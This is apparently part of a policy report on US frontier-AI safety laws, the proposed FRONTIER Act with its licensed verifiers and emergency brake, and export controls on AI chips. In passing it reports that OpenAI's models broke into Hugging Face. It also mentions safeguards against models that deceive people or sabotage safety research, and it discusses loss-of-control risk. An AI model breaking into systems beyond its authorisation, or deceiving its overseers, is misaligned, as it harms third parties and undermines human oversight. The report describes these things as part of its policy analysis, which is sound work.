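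**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

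The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff, but it covers reports of legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous but legal practice could therefore be left without protection.

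**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act.

### What New York and Illinois add

The original version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, borrows most of its definitions from California's law, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

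New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying its determination.

New York also requires registration. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the developer's main owners and its contacts for the authorities. Registered companies share the cost of administering the law, and the state publishes a list of them. Registration is much less demanding than licensing, because nobody has to judge a model safe before the company can register.

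A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets this office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The state can therefore move from general duties to specific ones as regulators learn more, without passing a new law each time. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar approach. California's emergency office has no comparable power. A separate department reviews the definitions in California's law every year but can only make recommendations to the legislature.

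Illinois has gone furthest towards verification. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's registration and 72-hour deadline. From January 2028 it also requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The law firm Cooley (2026) identifies the audit requirement as what separates Illinois from the other two states.

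The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted copy.

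These audits should make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows its framework. They are less useful against a weak framework, because the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements, which let the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
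| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
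| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| Registration | None | Renewed every 2 years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

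All three laws place almost no restrictions on access to the models. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they may publish the weights of a finished model and sell access to any customer other laws allow them to serve.

### Compliance since January 2026

Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce evidence, and most of it is confidential. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for incident reports and for companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which are all exempt from the state's public records law. Its first public report on incidents, which will be anonymised and aggregated, is due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can only compare what companies publish with what they promised.

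The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has done so twice with OpenAI. In February 2026 it alleged that the company had breached its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, which calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

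The second complaint came in September and concerned OpenAI's latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. The Midas Project is a private group, and only the Attorney General can take its allegations to court. Without SB 53, however, OpenAI would have had no legal duty to publish the assessments it had promised.

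*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company urged California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. That request is hard to reconcile with the complaint that SB 53 is already too burdensome, although a market leader can benefit from rules that cost its rivals more.

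In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have copied so much of the law's text that a weak reading of a clause in California could easily spread.

### Can companies set their own standard?

The main objection to these laws is that the developer writes the rules it must obey, and it can write them loosely. A company that skips a test it specifically promised risks a fine, but it has probably complied if it promised only to "consider appropriate testing". Careful lawyers will notice the difference, so frameworks may become vaguer. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the problem because it depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite.

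Supporters can answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and that legislators will learn from disclosure. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards. Incident reports should in time show which dangers are real. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the information. The narrow definition of an incident will exclude many informative failures, and the public will see only aggregate information about the rest.

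Supporters also argue that disclosure exposes companies to liability. None of the three laws lets an injured person sue for a breach of the disclosure rules, but all of them preserve duties under other laws. In a negligence case, a victim's lawyers could use published frameworks to show that the developer knew of a danger or skipped precautions that competitors took. State officials can also use other laws. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Pennsylvania Attorney General joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI and asserted that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

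This protection lasts only as long as legislators leave ordinary liability in place. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have exempted developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. A company could have published a weak protocol, followed it carelessly and still not had to compensate its victims.

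## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to assess whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. California, New York and Illinois leave that judgment to each developer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with two more members from each party. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a dangerous model. The bill thus combines a process-oriented system for normal times with an access-oriented power for emergencies.

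The sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed provision, under which federal law would preempt, or override, state laws for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The July bill is much shorter and deals only with frontier safety. King, who supports the bill, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

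### Three sizes of developer

Larger companies have more duties. The lowest tier, "frontier developer," covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, as in the state laws. (The introduced text misprints the figure as 10 times 26, or 260 operations.) The two higher tiers depend on what the company and its affiliates earned and what they spent on AI development over the previous 36 months.

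| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing assessment by an IVO |

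A company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter a tier. King objects that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. His example understates the gap, because a company that had spent $12 billion and earned $40 million would miss the middle tier as well as the top one, and would need neither a framework nor an audit. King would require a company to meet only one of the two tests. He also wants Commerce to be able to lower the compute threshold, which the bill only allows it to raise, and to add benchmark scores as a second trigger.

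A large developer's safety framework would cover much the same subjects as the framework California requires, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for it. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, at least if the requirements are demanding. An auditor, who would not need a licence, would check each year whether the company had followed its framework.

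The bill's definition of an incident is also broader than California's. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model both count, whether or not anyone is hurt. Fines reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a duty for 100 days could owe $100 million. The bill does not protect whistleblowers.

### How an IVO would work

Congress would set the goal, and private organisations seeking a licence would propose the tests in a plan submitted to the Under Secretary. The plan would have to explain which benchmarks and methods the organisation will use, how it will recommend corrections and check them, how it will keep up with the technology, and what qualifications its staff have. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan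 is adequate.

Once hired, the IVO can demand unredacted documents, records, systems and access to staff. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must record any material limit in its report. The assessment covers models the developer uses only internally.

The IVO has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet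 measure such probabilities reliably, so two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, although the gains may go mostly to the company and its customers while everyone shares the risk.

At least every six months, the IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new evidence undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report again within seven days.

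The FRONTIER Act is less clear about what happens after a bad report. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, but no clause expressly requires it to make the corrections or withhold the model. Commerce might close this gap through its rules on frameworks. Otherwise, a developer that disregards its IVO risks bad publicity and gives future plaintiffs useful evidence, but does not clearly violate any duty. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and must then do so within 72 hours.

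The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the plan proves materially misleading, if the IVO departs seriously from the plan or loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs good reason to put their doubts in writing.

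### The emergency brake

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term "catastrophic risk" means nearly the same as in California's law. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the Secretary to find only that the risk exists now, even if the harm itself might be years away.

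The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. For example, if the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary determination, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the request arrives on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

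Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but suing does not pause the order. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. However, the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order is issued, and every order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must also send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

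This power uses access-oriented means. An order can apply to particular groups of people, purposes or channels, so the Secretary could leave a model available to vetted hospitals and withdraw it from everyone else. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs (distillation). But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not stop a foreign rival that had copied the model's abilities on its own or recall weights that the public had already downloaded.

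The penalties are much heavier than those for paperwork offences. Each day of violation can cost $10 million, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

A statute that guarantees written reasons, deadlines and a route to court is clearly attractive after the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other powers to act for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival.

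### What would happen to the state laws

On catastrophic risk, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they fall outside those three areas.

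Whether the rest would survive depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, or only those that states adopt after Congress acts. For example, Illinois has already enacted its audit requirement, but no developer has to hire an auditor until 2028, so a court could plausibly call that obligation old or new.

King describes the preemption as more limited than in the June draft, and it is narrower in subject matter. But it has no expiry date, whereas the draft's would have ended after three years. It would apply from enactment, while developers would have another year to publish their first federal frameworks. States would keep a role in enforcement because their attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential reports and sue developers for violations.

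### Private governance and the company as the unit

Dean Ball helped to develop two of the bill's main ideas in 2025. IVOs closely resemble the private certifiers in Ball's governance plan. That plan, however, would encourage developers to volunteer by protecting them from lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to take part and gives them no such protection. The bill instead protects IVOs, which people could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

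King traces Ball's idea of licensed private regulators to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which government would set the objectives and private regulators would compete to meet them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Ball later joined Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in calling for more rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies.

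Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the other idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. As in Ball's governance plan, they argue that the model is too unstable to serve as a legal unit. Regulating each use burdens the many ordinary businesses that adopt AI and may miss dangers that arise inside the developer before any release. They would instead regulate the few companies at the frontier, identified by a characteristic such as their spending on AI research and development.

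The bill follows this argument in its upper tiers. An IVO examines a company's governance, security and internal use of AI across all its frontier models, and a company stays in the tier even if its next model needs less compute. But the law covers only companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and emergency orders apply to named models. A developer that used a more efficient method to reach the frontier below that threshold could stay outside the law, however much it spent.

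### OpenAI's blueprint and the case for government examiners

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, proposes "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally and preempts the state versions. The plan would keep the frameworks, yearly audits and whistleblower protections, and give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

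CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors, whose first priorities would include assessing progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, which conflicts with Ball's bargain. Its plan also includes an access-oriented measure, stronger export controls on chips.

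The details reflect the company's interests. The company would accept a federal examination that it could not fail, in exchange for relief from state rules. Its incident reports would cover only "deployed models", a limit that would probably have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face the following month. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) warns that preemption could leave a gap in protection.

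*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would give government much more of the work. It draws on how the United States handles nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

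Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. The framework also proposes weapons-style testing for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, and civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks. Its language is almost entirely about national security, yet most of its measures are process-oriented. It calls for stronger safeguards against theft and misuse but does not propose a list of permitted customers.

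| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | November framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Commerce sets minimum requirements; IVOs propose the tests | Developers choose safeguards; CAISI sets standards for assessments | Federal agencies, through hazard levels |
| Who checks? | Private auditors and licensed IVOs | CAISI, private auditors and certified assessors | Federal examiners inside the company |
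| Can government stop a model? | Yes, in an emergency | No | Not specified |
| State frontier-safety laws | Preempted in three areas | Preempted | Not addressed |

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a similar design in August. ARI (2026) wants binding federal standards and government examiners first, with private verifiers added only once a market exists that can resist industry capture. In ARI's example, a fictional developer called Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it uses a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then test the model. These specialists are separate from the examiners who work at Unicorn every day, which should help if those examiners have grown too close to the company.

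### Can private verifiers do the job?

A very large developer would choose its own IVO and normally pay it. Issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid credit-rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer in a hurry might also like an IVO that asks few questions, and King does not explain why such an IVO would lose business.

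The threat of losing a licence is a better answer. Commerce can also order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, which makes a lenient IVO easier to catch. The remaining gaps look fixable. The bill forbids compliance auditors, but not IVOs, from charging fees that depend on the result, and it doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Commerce could address both in its conflict-of-interest rules. The IVO's near-immunity from lawsuits is harder to fix, because only Congress could change it.

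A shortage of verifiers may be harder to overcome. Narayanan and colleagues doubted in 2025 that the United States had enough independent auditors. Khan similarly objects to OpenAI's plan, arguing that a market for assessors does not yet exist and that government might do the work faster and more independently. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at the companies they would be assessing. King hopes that former engineers from those companies will set up IVOs, but the more strictly Commerce interprets independence, the fewer of them will qualify. If only two or three IVOs were operating, Commerce might also hesitate to revoke a licence, since developers would have few other verifiers to use.

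The bill addresses some of this. IVOs may subcontract to specialists, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one with capacity for a client. If Commerce took its full 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, the deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment. If no organisation qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin, though the simpler compliance audits would go ahead.

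Government examiners would avoid the commercial conflict, but they would come from the same small pool of experts. The EU's evaluation unit has only 36 people, which suggests that relying on government examiners is risky. Funding is a problem for both designs. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, while the FRONTIER Act authorises nothing for its new Under Secretary beyond fees to cover the cost of registration. ARI's sequence, with public examiners first and private ones later, is safer if Congress funds it. Without that funding, IVOs are more likely to get the work done, but Commerce would have few people to check their work.

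### After the midterm elections

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. The bill has not become law. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

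The FRONTIER Act would compete with other federal proposals. A bipartisan bill from July, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so in line to chair it, outlined her own framework. Its six principles, presented in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for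 Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), address other AI harms as well as catastrophic risks.

How much federal law should limit state laws will be among the hardest points to settle. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits. They also wanted any federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. The FRONTIER Act would instead prevent states from adding new obligations in the three areas it covers.

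## US controls on chips and model weights

Since October 2022, the executive branch has controlled who may buy the chips that AI developers depend on, while Congress debates how those developers should behave. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, writes the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets BIS skip the public consultation that most US regulations require, so a new rule can take effect the day BIS publishes it. The chip controls are the most developed access-oriented regime for frontier AI, and on paper they also covered model weights for almost two years.

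### Why control chips

A government that wants to limit access to frontier AI could try to control data, algorithms, finished models or chips. The first three are information, which people can copy easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control. They are detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable, because sellers can withhold them from particular buyers. They are quantifiable, because officials can count them and measure their speed. Finally, a few companies dominate the hardest steps in making them, including design, fabrication and production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

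Much of this supply chain is in Asia and Europe, but US law covers most of it. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore needs the same permission as one made in Arizona.

Sastry and colleagues also say that such controls could fail if buyers smuggle chips or rival countries build their own supply chains. Like compute thresholds, chip controls may also miss dangerous models that don't need much compute.

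### How BIS scores a chip

The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the score comes out about the same either way. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

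989 × 16 = 15,824

A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in category 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled. The H200 scores more than three times that.

A second test catches smaller chips. BIS divides a chip's TPP by the area of its processor in square millimetres to get its "performance density". The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 enters the same category if its density is 5.92 or more. If Nvidia cut the H200's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main threshold of 4,800, but would still need the same licence because its density would remain 19.4. Without this test, a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from many chips that each had a TPP just under 4,800.

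### From one country to the whole world

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of advanced chips and some of the machines that make them. It feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI to plan operations, improve autonomous weapons systems and monitor citizens.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rules a year later, changing the performance measures and extending the licence requirement to more countries. It also began to require a licence for chips going anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

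Chips still reached China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying them through subsidiaries in countries without controls. In President Biden's last week in office, BIS responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to any country, with exceptions that divided countries into three groups.

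Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS would normally refuse licence applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, including Brazil and Poland, would each have a national cap on chips.

Each country's cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H200s, roughly three times the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The US government could double the cap for a country that promised to protect the chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 H200s per buyer each year needed only a notice to BIS, not a licence. A company that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 H200s in each country by 2027, outside the national cap. Large cloud companies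 from the partner countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere if they kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in the partner group. American ones had to keep at least half in the United States.

For companies that passed the review, BIS set allowances that would keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models. It argued that the delay would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the technology spread. The argument concerns safety as well as strategy, and would hold even if no foreign government were hostile.

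The AI Diffusion Rule also created control number 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so it wanted the most advanced ones stored abroad only under strict security. The rule placed no new restrictions on using these models through an API. A company in Jakarta could have paid to use one of these American models, but would have needed US permission to hold a copy of its weights.

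### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would withdraw the rule and write a replacement. A press release does not repeal a regulation, but BIS did not enforce the requirements, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). Another firm, Pillsbury, notes that companies had to judge for themselves how much legal risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to decide the legal status of the press release.

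The United States then loosened its policy towards China. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States 25% of the proceeds. The payment is hard to justify on security grounds because it does not reduce the chips' military usefulness.

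The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials now review applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must check every shipment, though it may test only a sample. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

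Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to US customers, it could apply to send 100,000 to China, twice the ordinary cap that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for Brazil.

The administration tightened the controls again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th, three days after its release for public inspection. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, and replaced the worldwide licence requirement with one for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

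Singapore's government objected to the implication, stressing the country's strong rule of law and saying it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

The November rule also covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been able to rent them in foreign data centres. Now anyone who supplies chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies access to a "significant" amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, counted across all linked data centres that work as one system. Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.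 Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about four years to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold is low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model. It is less effective at stopping a company from running a finished model. Copies of a model do not have to communicate with each other, so a Chinese company could run them on smaller clusters rented from several unconnected providers.

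| Transfer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to China | Licence; officials decide case by case |
| More powerful chips to China | Licence; normally refused |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in a third country | Licence; normally refused |
| Advanced chips to the five countries added in November | Licence, with an exemption for American-owned buyers |
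| Chips for a data centre that rents significant compute to Chinese companies | Licence; officials decide case by case |
| Model weights | No category of their own since the repeal of 4E091 |

This combination has an odd result: a Chinese company may have a better chance of obtaining H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text of the latest rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to BIS itself. Congress did not vote on any of these reversals. The executive can therefore respond to a loophole within weeks, but a company planning a data centre that will run for ten years cannot rely on the rules lasting a year.

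### Published weights

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models, in line with BIS's general practice of not requiring licences for published technology. Export law regulates transfers from one party to another, but anyone can download a public file without an exporter's help. Under 4E091, a developer would have needed a licence to give its weights to a single company in Brazil, but could have published the same weights for anyone to download without one. US rules also give officials little control over weights published by foreign developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

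Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at two chokepoints. The first is before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies of the weights. Officials can require security against theft at that stage, and in June 2026 they used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models. The second is the hardware needed to run a downloaded model.

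How much the hardware limit helps depends on what the user wants to do. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on four H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A company that wants to serve millions of customers, or train a successor, needs thousands of chips, so export controls can hinder it. A criminal group that wants one private copy needs only a fraction of one server, which it could rent or buy almost anywhere.

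### Smuggling and shell companies

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He admitted that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In his written testimony, he described new software for detecting smuggled chips but conceded that no company could stop the smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

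The size of that trade is still unknown. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) calls the number of diverted chips the most important thing for the hearings to establish. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but he did not tell them.

Megaspeed's history, which McGuire takes largely from reporting in The New York Times, shows how a company could get around the rules. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Three weeks later, a newly created Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still won a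 large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was formally a Singaporean company.

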